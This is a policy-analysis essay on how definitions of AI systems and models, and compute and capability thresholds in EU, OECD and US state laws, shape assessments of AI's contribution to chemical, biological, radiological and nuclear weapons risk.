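# Defining AI systems and the scope of chemical, biological and nuclear risk in policy analysis

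## What an analysis of AI and weapons of mass destruction has to define

In policy debate, artificial intelligence (AI) loosely means software that works out from the data it receives how to produce an output, such as a forecast, a text or a recommendation. Laws define it more precisely, but their definitions differ. Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) is a collective name for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it also has several official definitions. Governments, AI companies and arms-control researchers now ask whether AI makes these weapons more dangerous. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 to discuss this question for nuclear and biological weapons.

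An analysis of AI and weapons of mass destruction has to define its terms before weighing any evidence, because its conclusions depend in large part on those definitions. "AI" can mean a chatbot, a program that predicts the shape of a protein, or software that sorts radar signals in a warning centre. "Risk" can mean the chance that a terrorist group learns something new, or that a head of government has less time to think during a crisis.

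### Models, systems and kinds of AI

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs are good enough. An AI system is the product people use, which combines the model with an interface, standing instructions, data sources, filters and permissions.

The line between an AI model and an AI system is not clear-cut. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, and 43 definitions of a model, many of which define it only as part of a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that uses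 them. Everything else belongs to the system, including a chatbot's standing instructions and any database it searches. They leave partly unresolved whether filters belong to the model or the system, because some filters are themselves trained.

An online shop shows the difference between a model and a system. The shop's recommendation model estimates which items a customer will like. The system around it collects live data on customers and moves paid promotions up the list, so the first item on the screen may not be the one the model ranked first. The difference can also cause problems for regulators. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the service, but the data may have stayed embedded in the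 model.

The same gap can arise in weapons policy. Filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs help stop it from answering dangerous questions, but they are usually separate from the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, notes that users can remove the safeguards from such open-weight models more easily and run them where nobody is monitoring their use. So one tester can be right that the finished product is safe while another is right that the model without its filters is dangerous.

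Some analysts think even the system is too small a unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, argues that the relevant unit is often the "human–machine ecosystem", meaning the software plus the operators, procedures and institutions that act on its output. This is clearly right for a command post, where an alert has no effect until an officer believes it. But it is harder to write a rule about what a developer must test before release if the unit is the whole ecosystem, which is one reason regulators still usually regulate models and systems.

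A second distinction separates models by their output. A predictive model estimates something, such as how likely a bank's borrower is to default. A generative model makes new content, such as a letter to that borrower. Both kinds can be a weapons concern, because an estimate of toxicity can help someone find toxic molecules as well as avoid them. Bengio and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to do the opposite.

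Models also differ in breadth. A chess program does one thing, while a general-purpose model can summarise a report, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Bengio and colleagues also class some biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data to do things like predict or design proteins, as general-purpose AI. They include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because models of that sort adapt to a variety of tasks within biology. Most people would call such tools specialised. The broader definition is defensible, but it means that two authors can both write "general-purpose AI" when only one of them includes biology tools.

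### The four weapon types

Chemical weapons injure through the toxic effects of chemicals, and biological weapons through disease-causing organisms or the poisons that living things produce. RAND's *Radiological Weapons and Warfare* page describes radiological weapons as devices that disperse radioactive material. They don't need a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The usual abbreviation for the four is CBRN.

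Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats are grouped together because of their scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes them as classes of threat that could harm a large number of people, and notes that some authors add explosives and write CBRNE. All four also grew out of science that people first pursued for peaceful ends. AI may still affect the four differently. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) rated the risk of AI widening access to nuclear and radiological weapons as lower than for chemical and biological ones, because the materials are so hard to get. A claim about "CBRN risk" based only on virology tests is therefore of little use for judging the risk from nuclear weapons.

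### Two relations between AI and these weapons

AI can help a lone novice, a trained scientist, an armed group or a government with a secret programme to make or use a weapon of mass destruction. The AI may be a commercial product whose developer never wanted it used that way. The important question is whether AI lets these people do something they could not do before, or do it faster.

A state can also build AI into its existing weapons and command systems. The greatest concern is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Even without malicious intent, a mistaken warning and a short deadline would be enough for this to go wrong.

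Much of the literature on AI safety uses definitions that exclude the second relation, usually without saying so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* classes CBRN risk as intentional harm by competent humans, which excludes accidents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise defines it as adversarial use of frontier models. Nuclear specialists often start with that second relation instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which experts saw significant room for policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

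AI's defensive uses further complicate the assessment of risk. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as to enable more sophisticated weapons. An analyst who counts only the harmful uses can say that AI adds a danger, but would have to weigh the defensive gains against it before saying that AI raises risk overall.

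### From a definition to a recommendation

If an analyst defines the subject as the misuse of frontier models by people who want to cause mass harm, the cases will be chatbots and malicious users. The evidence will therefore come from tests of what the models know and trials of how much they help. That evidence can support a recommendation to AI developers about safeguards, but not one about early-warning software, which was not among the cases. So narrow a study is legitimate, but quoting its result as a finding about "AI and WMD" is misleading, because readers may be reassured about nuclear command when the study did not examine it.

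The sentence "AI raises WMD risk" shows how far apart the results can land.

On one reading, the sentence means that chatbots help novices work towards a biological or chemical weapon. The evidence is mixed but has grown more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also describe a study in which models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small samples and weaker models. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 releases because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. On this reading, the policy is to test models before release, filter requests, and restrict access to the most capable versions.

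Others may mean that specialised biological tools extend what skilled people can design, in which case chatbots matter much less. The evidence for this comes from surveys of the tools, two of which Bengio and colleagues cite. One found high misuse potential in 23% of the highest-performing tools, of which 61.5% were fully open source. The other found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. These figures measure exposure and do not show whether anyone has misused a tool. They are a reason to limit access to the riskiest tools and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that harmful designs are harder to physically produce. The two readings overlap somewhat, since AI agents (systems that take actions through other software) can now operate specialised tools for users who lack the training.

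The third reading is about nuclear command. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that faster decision-making leaves less time for human judgement and may lead commanders to rely on AI recommendations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it unlikely that any government will let a machine decide to launch, and sees the danger in arms racing and human miscalculation. The remedies are up to states. According to the magazine War on the Rocks, China joined the United States in November 2024 in publicly affirming that people must keep control over nuclear weapons. Human control may not be enough, since interviews with 32 experts for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* raised the concern that AI and other technologies can corrupt the information on which those people decide.

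Any of the three readings could be true while the other two are false, and the policies cannot replace one another. For example, a better chatbot filter has no effect on a warning centre, and a joint statement on launch authority does not change the market for synthetic DNA.

Some experts who appear to disagree about AI and weapons of mass destruction are addressing different questions. Bajema and Zarka (2026) spent a year mapping where AI might enter the development of these weapons over the next five to ten years, and conclude in *Revolution or Evolution* that it "does not yet constitute a revolution". AI Frontiers holds that AI is making nuclear war more likely. A policymaker could accept both claims, because the first concerns how actors acquire weapons and the second concerns how governments might stumble into using them.

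### The choices, in order

An analyst who wants a conclusion that others can check has six choices to make and write down.

1. **The AI system.** Does the analysis cover only software that learns from data, or also a program that follows rules its engineers wrote? Much older military software is of the latter kind. The analyst also has to say whether the unit is a model, a system, or a system with its human operators.
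2. **The models covered.** An analysis can take in frontier models alone, or specialised biological and chemical tools as well. A scope that rests on size or cost may miss a small model with one dangerous ability.
3. **The degree of autonomy.** Some software gives advice on which a person then acts. Some takes actions itself. The same model can do either, depending on the tools and permissions that somebody gives it.
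4. **The weapon type.** An analyst should name which of the four types the evidence concerns, and whether the question is about acquiring such a weapon or about a state's control of weapons it already has.
5. **The actor, the stage and the baseline.** A novice and a state laboratory lack different things, and help with early research is not help with delivery. Any claim of uplift, the increase in an actor's ability that is due to AI, also needs a statement of what the same actor could have done without it.
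6. **The level that triggers action.** Somebody has to say how much ability or harm is enough to require safeguards. xAI's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, focuses on requests that carry a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and counts cyberattacks on critical infrastructure alongside weapons of mass destruction.

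The order of these definitions can vary. The Federation of American Scientists starts its questions for policymakers with the actor, asking whether it is a human, a human working with AI, or an autonomous system. A defence planner might sensibly start with the weapon and work back to the software. Starting with the software shows the analyst early whether a given rule could apply, because AI laws and developers' policies attach their duties to models and systems. The trigger belongs near the end in any order, because the figure of 100 deaths means little until the analyst has said which system might contribute to those deaths, who might use it, and how likely the deaths would have been without it.

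## Deciding what counts as an AI system

Governments have already had to decide, for their own laws, whether a program that only follows its engineers' rules is AI, and an analyst can use their answers. Many of these are based on a single definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. The laws that build on it still differ on borderline cases.

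### One sentence and its descendants

Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a collection of AI definitions, includes the OECD's first definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that could make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people had set. The definition did not specify how the system arrives at its output, so read literally, it covers a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales.

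The US Congress used nearly the same words in a law of January 2021, and its definition is now section 9401(3) of title 15 in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Congress added a sentence saying that AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. A lawyer could read that sentence as a set of conditions or as a loose description of how AI usually works. A chatbot would qualify under either reading, but a program that only compares sensor readings with fixed limits could qualify only under the second, because it builds no model. Congress also defined machine learning separately, as one application of AI, so it evidently considered AI to include more than software that learns.

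American defence analysts are likely to encounter this wording. *Artificial Intelligence*, a topic page from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, reproduces it in full. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also adopted it and defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI. Under that definition, a whole warning centre would count as an AI system if just one of its components used machine learning.

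In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The definition now describes a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, which brings in generated text and images. It added adaptiveness because, as its *AI system definition update* explains, some systems keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

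The AI Act is the main European Union (EU) law on AI. The Council of the European Union (2024), which represents the member governments, reported modifying the Act's draft definition to align it more closely with the OECD's revised one. The American statute still has the older wording, so analysts in Europe and the United States often work from different versions of the definition.

### The seven elements of the EU definition

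The EU definition deserves the closest look because officials have explained it at length. The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the binding text of the AI Act's definitions online. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the first of these, the definition of an AI system, into seven elements. According to CEDPO's *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, the Commission first published these guidelines in February 2025. The formal version dates from July.

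| Wording of Article 3(1) | Status | How the European Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Necessary | Hardware and software together. Quantum and even biological computers qualify. |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Necessary | Some independence from people. A system has enough if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, even when a person enters every input. |
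| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional | Learning while in use. The word "may" means that a system can lack it and still be AI. |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Necessary | A goal that the developer encoded, or one that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour. |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Necessary and decisive | Developers built the system with machine learning or with techniques that reason from encoded knowledge. |
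| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Necessary, but any one will do | The four kinds differ in how much is left for a person to do. |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Necessary | Moving a robot arm counts, and so does changing data or other software. |

Learning after deployment is an optional element of the definition. Many chatbots run on a model whose parameters stay fixed between releases, and a protein model that a laboratory downloads does not usually learn from the laboratory's work. Both still count as AI, and an analyst who excludes them as "not really learning" is treating the optional element as a requirement.

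Whether software counts as an AI system under Article 3(1) depends almost entirely on inference, because the other five necessary elements do little to distinguish AI from ordinary software. A payroll program, for example, runs on a machine, has an objective, calculates sums that nobody specified in advance and changes records in a database. Article 3(1) also has no criterion for a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

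### Why inference decides

All software turns inputs into outputs, so inference must mean something narrower if it is to exclude anything. The European Commission emphasizes the words "how to" and looks mainly at how developers built the system. It accepts two kinds of technique. In machine learning, a system learns from data how to reach an objective, as when a spam filter learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or not. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The Act's Recital 12, an explanatory passage attached to the law, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

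The Commission then lists software that falls outside the definition. It excludes basic data processing, which covers databases, ordinary spreadsheets and charts of past sales. It also excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, and simple predictions, such as a forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average. The oddest exclusion is for systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, among which the Commission names linear and logistic regression. Regression fits a formula to past data to estimate a quantity (linear) or a probability (logistic). The Commission concedes that such models can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

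The Commission considers many years of established use one sign of such a model. A technique can therefore drop out of the definition over time, even if it remains just as capable. The exclusion also covers some software that contains machine learning. The Commission's example is a weather model in which a learned component replaces slow calculations about clouds and turbulence. By the same reasoning, a program that emergency planners use to predict where a toxic cloud will drift might not count as AI, even if a neural network does some of the calculations.

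The scheme is hard to apply consistently to expert systems, which store rules supplied by specialists and use software called an inference engine to combine them and reach a conclusion about a new case. The European Commission's guidelines count these as AI and give the example of early programs that worked from a patient's symptoms towards a diagnosis. But people wrote all the rules in those programs, and Recital 12 is supposed to exclude systems based on human-written rules. Later in the guidelines, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" but gives manufacturers little help in telling these from those that count as AI. Chess programs raise a similar problem. The guidelines list search methods as an AI technique but exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula.

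The most workable reading is that a program counts as an AI system if nobody laid out the whole path from input to output. An alarm that sounds whenever a measurement passes a fixed limit does not count, because an engineer laid out that path. An expert system can count, because it may chain together hundreds of rules and reach a conclusion about a patient that none of the specialists who supplied the rules had considered. This is only a difference of degree, though, so a warning program with enough interacting rules could also count as an AI system.

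The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The Court's first cases are ordinary commercial disputes. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian telephone customer who did not pay his bills and argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under the Act. In EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a Sofia court asks whether software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" is a high-risk AI system when an expert witness relies on it. That question groups automation with AI, although Recital 12 tries to distinguish them. Neither dispute concerns weapons, but a ruling on the phone bill could affect whether other software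 that calculates by formula counts as an AI system.

### Five test cases

Five imaginary cases, each modelled on a familiar kind of software, show what the definitions do in practice.

1. A missile-warning program compares satellite and radar readings with limits that its engineers chose, and alerts an officer when the readings pass them.
2. A toxicity predictor is a logistic regression that a chemist has fitted to a table of substances of known toxicity. It estimates how likely another substance is to be toxic.
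3. A protein model is a neural network that learned from a large collection of protein data. It predicts the shapes of proteins or proposes new ones.
4. A chatbot is a large language model behind a chat window, with the company's standing instructions and filters around it.
5. The model with tools is the chatbot's model again, but its operator has connected it to search and to other programs and has given it permission to act.

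| Test case | OECD wording of 2023 | EU Article 3(1), with the European Commission's guidelines | U.S. Code, section 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning program | Doubtful. Knowledge-based approaches count as AI, but checking a reading against a fixed limit is barely inference. | No. People wrote every rule and the program only carries them out. | Doubtful. It makes recommendations towards a human-defined objective, but it builds no model from what its sensors detect. |
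| Toxicity predictor | Yes. It derived its formula from data, and the wording has no exception for simple methods. | Probably not. It learned from data, but by a long-established regression method. | Yes. Automated analysis turned data into a model, and the model makes predictions. |
| Protein model | Yes. It learned from data how to generate predictions or designs. | Yes, once somebody builds it into a usable system. Learning from data is a listed technique. | Yes. It uses a learned model to make predictions. |
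| Chatbot | Yes. It infers how to generate content. | Yes. Language models are among the examples of machine learning. | Almost certainly. The list of outputs omits content, but the answers include predictions and recommendations. |
| Model with tools | Yes. It infers as the chatbot does, and its outputs include decisions. | Yes. The inference is the same, and more autonomy cannot take a system out of the definition. | Yes. Its decisions change virtual environments. |

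The toxicity predictor's status under EU law is the least certain in the table. Two points suggest that it counts as AI. The European Commission gives fraud detection as an example of AI, and a bank can run fraud detection on logistic regression. The Commission's exclusion of regression also appears under a heading about optimisation, which is not what the chemist is doing. However, the method is old and simple, and the Commission treats those features as signs of basic data processing. If the chemist replaced the regression with a neural network trained on the same data, the answer would change to a fairly confident yes, even though the new model might be hardly more accurate and no more open to misuse.

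The protein model's classification as an AI system is conditional because a file of parameters in an online archive is only a model, not a system. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines do not cover where a model ends and a system begins.

The model with tools raises the opposite difficulty, since it could look like several systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises separate draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which the Commission published in May 2026. Where linked or agentic systems serve one high-risk purpose, the draft treats the combination as a single AI system, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Weapons analysts would benefit from the same approach, because a language model, a search tool and a protein model may each pass a safety test that the three together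 would fail.

Of the five entries in the table, the missile-warning program has the weakest case for being called AI, yet an error in it could have the worst consequences. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk separately, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its definition of an AI system includes neither. A false alert can frighten a government whether or not the software uses machine learning, and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came long before today's techniques. Classifying the program as "not AI" therefore describes how engineers built it and is no evidence that it is safe.

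### The military exclusion is a separate test

Suppose the contractor now replaces the fixed limits in the warning program with a neural network that has learned to recognise launches. The program becomes an AI system under all three definitions, but the AI Act still does not apply to it. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems that organisations market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the organisation is an army or a private company.

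The grounds for this exclusion are constitutional rather than technological. The Act's own justification, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, rests on the EU treaty and on the special character of European defence policy, which public international law also governs. Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed several duties but left Article 2(3) and the definition of an AI system unchanged, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

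The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so it can apply to one copy of a product and not another. If a defence ministry licenses an ordinary chatbot and uses it only for military planning, the Act does not cover that use, but it still covers the public version. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a summary for businesses, describes the exclusion as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, a test the ministry's chatbot would fail. The Act's wording prevails, but anyone who relies on the summary will misjudge military uses of civilian products, which are common with general-purpose models.

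The scope of "national security" is also uncertain. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argues that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, and that the Act does too little to address the overlap. If a police force and an intelligence service both ran software that flags suspicious purchases of chemicals, the Act might apply to only one of them.

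The Act also exempts research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market, so a university group could train and test a powerful protein model for years before the Act applied to it. Even among systems that qualify as AI, the European Commission expects the vast majority to face no requirements under the Act.

A list of cases drawn from "AI systems subject to the AI Act" will therefore include no nuclear command software. Whether software is AI is a separate question from whether a particular law applies to it. The original warning program is not AI and its neural replacement is, but the Act applies to neither.

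### Broad or narrow

A broad definition of an AI system includes any automation that produces a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. This breadth is very useful in this field because states have used computers in missile warning for decades, and an analyst who leaves that experience out has few real events to learn from. But it also combines findings about very different systems. If a study pools forty years of warning software and reports a rate of false alarms, that rate mostly reflects hand-written rules and is of little use for judging neural networks, which fail in different ways.

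A narrow definition of AI makes claims easier to check. A researcher can test, for example, whether language models improve novices' scores on a laboratory test. But a study that counts only software that uses machine learning might report that AI has never caused a nuclear false alarm, only because the software that did was too old to use it. Under the same definition, a government that promised to keep AI out of launch decisions could still automate them with hand-written rules. The affirmation that the United States and China made in November 2024 is better in this respect because it concerns human control, so it applies to any kind of software.

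Naming techniques can make a definition of AI more precise. *International definitions of AI*, a side-by-side comparison of national texts, includes a 2023 Canadian draft that listed genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning. The drafters then added "or another technique", which removed most of that precision. They also limited the definition to systems that process "data related to human activities". A protein model trained on molecular data might well have fallen outside it, even though such a model could be relevant to biological weapons risk.

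No definition suits every purpose, so the analyst should first write down the decision the study is meant to inform, then cover all the software that decision could affect. If a defence ministry wants to know how to test warning software before officers rely on it, the study should include rule-based programs, because an untested rule can fail as badly as an untested neural network. An accurate label for that study is "automation in nuclear warning", and it should report results separately for programs that learned from data and those that did not.

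An analysis of whether learned models help people acquire chemical or biological weapons excludes the warning program. It includes the toxicity predictor, whether or not the Commission counts logistic regression as AI, because an old method can still help someone find toxic substances. A company asking whether the AI Act applies to its product cannot choose a definition to suit its question. It has to apply Article 3(1) as written and then check the exclusions in Article 2.

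## Deciding which models are covered

A chemist can fit a toxicity predictor on a laptop, while the model behind a chatbot may take months to train in a data centre. Both can count as AI, but no government wants to put the same duties on both. Lawmakers and researchers therefore pick out a smaller group of models, which they may choose by how much computation went into training, how many kinds of task a model can do, or how it performs on tests of dangerous abilities. Analysts want to know whether a model would help somebody cause mass harm. All three measures are substitutes for that, and they fail in different cases.

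### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. Each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times as much.

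The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission uses it anyway because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Compute is also useful to regulators because a developer can work it out before training ends, long before anyone has tested the model.

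Compute measures how much processing went into training a model but doesn't account for the training data or the model's purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, designed its training data to exclude viruses known to infect humans. A version that included those viruses could use almost the same compute but have quite different potential for misuse. A model that poses no weapons risk, such as a very large chess program, can also use a lot of compute.

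### Generality

Generality, the breadth of tasks a model can do, is mainly a proxy for reach, because developers build broadly useful models into many products that many people use. It is a poor proxy for severity, because a model limited to a single task in biology can still be dangerous.

Generality is also hard to measure. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no test for either. The European Commission decided that a complete list of tasks was not feasible, so it looks at the form of the output instead, checking whether the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model as wide a range of abilities.

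That works well for chatbots but less well for biology, where Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose even though it does not generate text.

### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to judge whether it should be covered, but someone first has to decide which abilities matter and build a fair test of them. Testing can happen only once the model exists, and the results show only the abilities that the testers managed to draw out.

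The science behind such tests is young. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on language models and biological tools and found it to be at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. Its conclusion that the models of the time posed no immediate risk is now out of date, given later, stronger virology results. Its criticism of the methods holds up better, since Bengio and colleagues still want larger studies to confirm the newer results.

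The newer American laws use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and use the tests to determine how dangerous those models are. In the engrossed text that preceded final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. This approach is sensible for expensive general models, but it does not require testing for models below the compute threshold, even if they are dangerous.

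### The current rules

The EU has two tiers. The European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce one of the listed kinds of output. Developers of such models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that the Act should not cover the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 that might be.

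In exceptional cases, coverage depends on what a model can do rather than on the criterion. A model built only to transcribe speech is outside the tier even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is inside it if it turns out to be broadly capable.

The upper tier is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this tier. On paper, a model's capabilities can override the compute threshold in either direction. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that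 has them.

Three American states have set a much higher compute threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes which models California's SB 53 covers. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

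The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models above 10^26 operations if the compute had cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered cheaper models distilled from such a model, with a cost threshold of $5 million. Distillation uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the current definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model above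 10^26 operations.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Both SB 315 and the RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, and that its main addition is independent audits. SB 315 counts the compute used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages.

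The 10^26 threshold is older than any of these laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and which required developers to report such models to the federal government. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The states kept the general threshold but didn't adopt the biological one.

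A later federal order on a voluntary regime for frontier models contains no compute figure. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### One protein model under every rule

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, can propose new proteins. Its developers say the largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a lot for a biology model.

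| Rule | Compute line | Other condition | Does it cover ESM3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, general line (revoked) | 10^26 | None | No. ESM3 used about 1% of the compute. |
| US order of 2023, biological line (revoked) | 10^23 | Mainly biological sequence data | Probably. ESM3 used about ten times the compute. |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Probably not. It passes on compute and fails on output. |
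| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Must be a general-purpose model | No. It used about a tenth of the compute. |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Broad data, general output, many tasks | No. It used about 1% of the compute and is probably too specialised. |

The third row is the debatable one. Scientists write proteins as strings of letters, so one could argue, at a stretch, that ESM3 generates text. But the European Commission singled out language because it lets a model communicate and reason about almost anything, which a string of amino acids does not. The Commission's nearest example is a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP, which it places outside the tier. A better argument for coverage is that ESM3 can do many distinct tasks within biology. Whether these are distinct enough is a matter of judgement, and the guidelines do not discuss a protein model.

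There is a smaller doubt about the second row, because ESM3 also learned from the structures and functions of proteins, and somebody would have had to decide whether its data were "mainly" sequences. Even so, the only rule in the table written with such a model in mind is no longer in force. It required a report to the government but did not restrict what the developer could build or release, so its removal affects officials' knowledge of such models more than their power to stop them.

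The missile-warning program has no training compute because it was never trained, and the toxicity predictor's is negligible. Whether a law covers the chatbot depends on the underlying model. Connecting that model to tools adds no training compute, so these thresholds treat the chatbot and the model with tools alike, however much the two differ in use.

Changes to a model that use little compute can also fall outside the rules. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission explains. For an original trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three times the compute used to train ESM3. A small group could train an open model on a good deal of specialist biology with far less compute.

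### Why a fixed line drifts

Lawmakers set a fixed compute threshold, but the models above and below it keep changing. Developers keep using more compute for training, so more models exceed the threshold. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today and that analysts project about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projections are right, "frontier model" in state law will soon include many models that are nowhere near the frontier.

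Meanwhile, a given ability takes less compute to produce over time. Distillation is the clearest example, and the first version of New York's definition allowed for it by setting the cost threshold for distilled models at a twentieth of the ordinary one. The amended definition has no separate threshold for them, so a small model with most of a large one's abilities can fall outside it. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed. If they halved the requirement for some dangerous ability every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would need about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below both the EU's upper threshold and the American one. The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady fall would eventually bring the model below both thresholds.

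Raising the threshold addresses the first kind of drift but worsens the second, and lowering it does the opposite. If the threshold is set in dollars, falling hardware prices can also put a model below it even when the compute has not changed.

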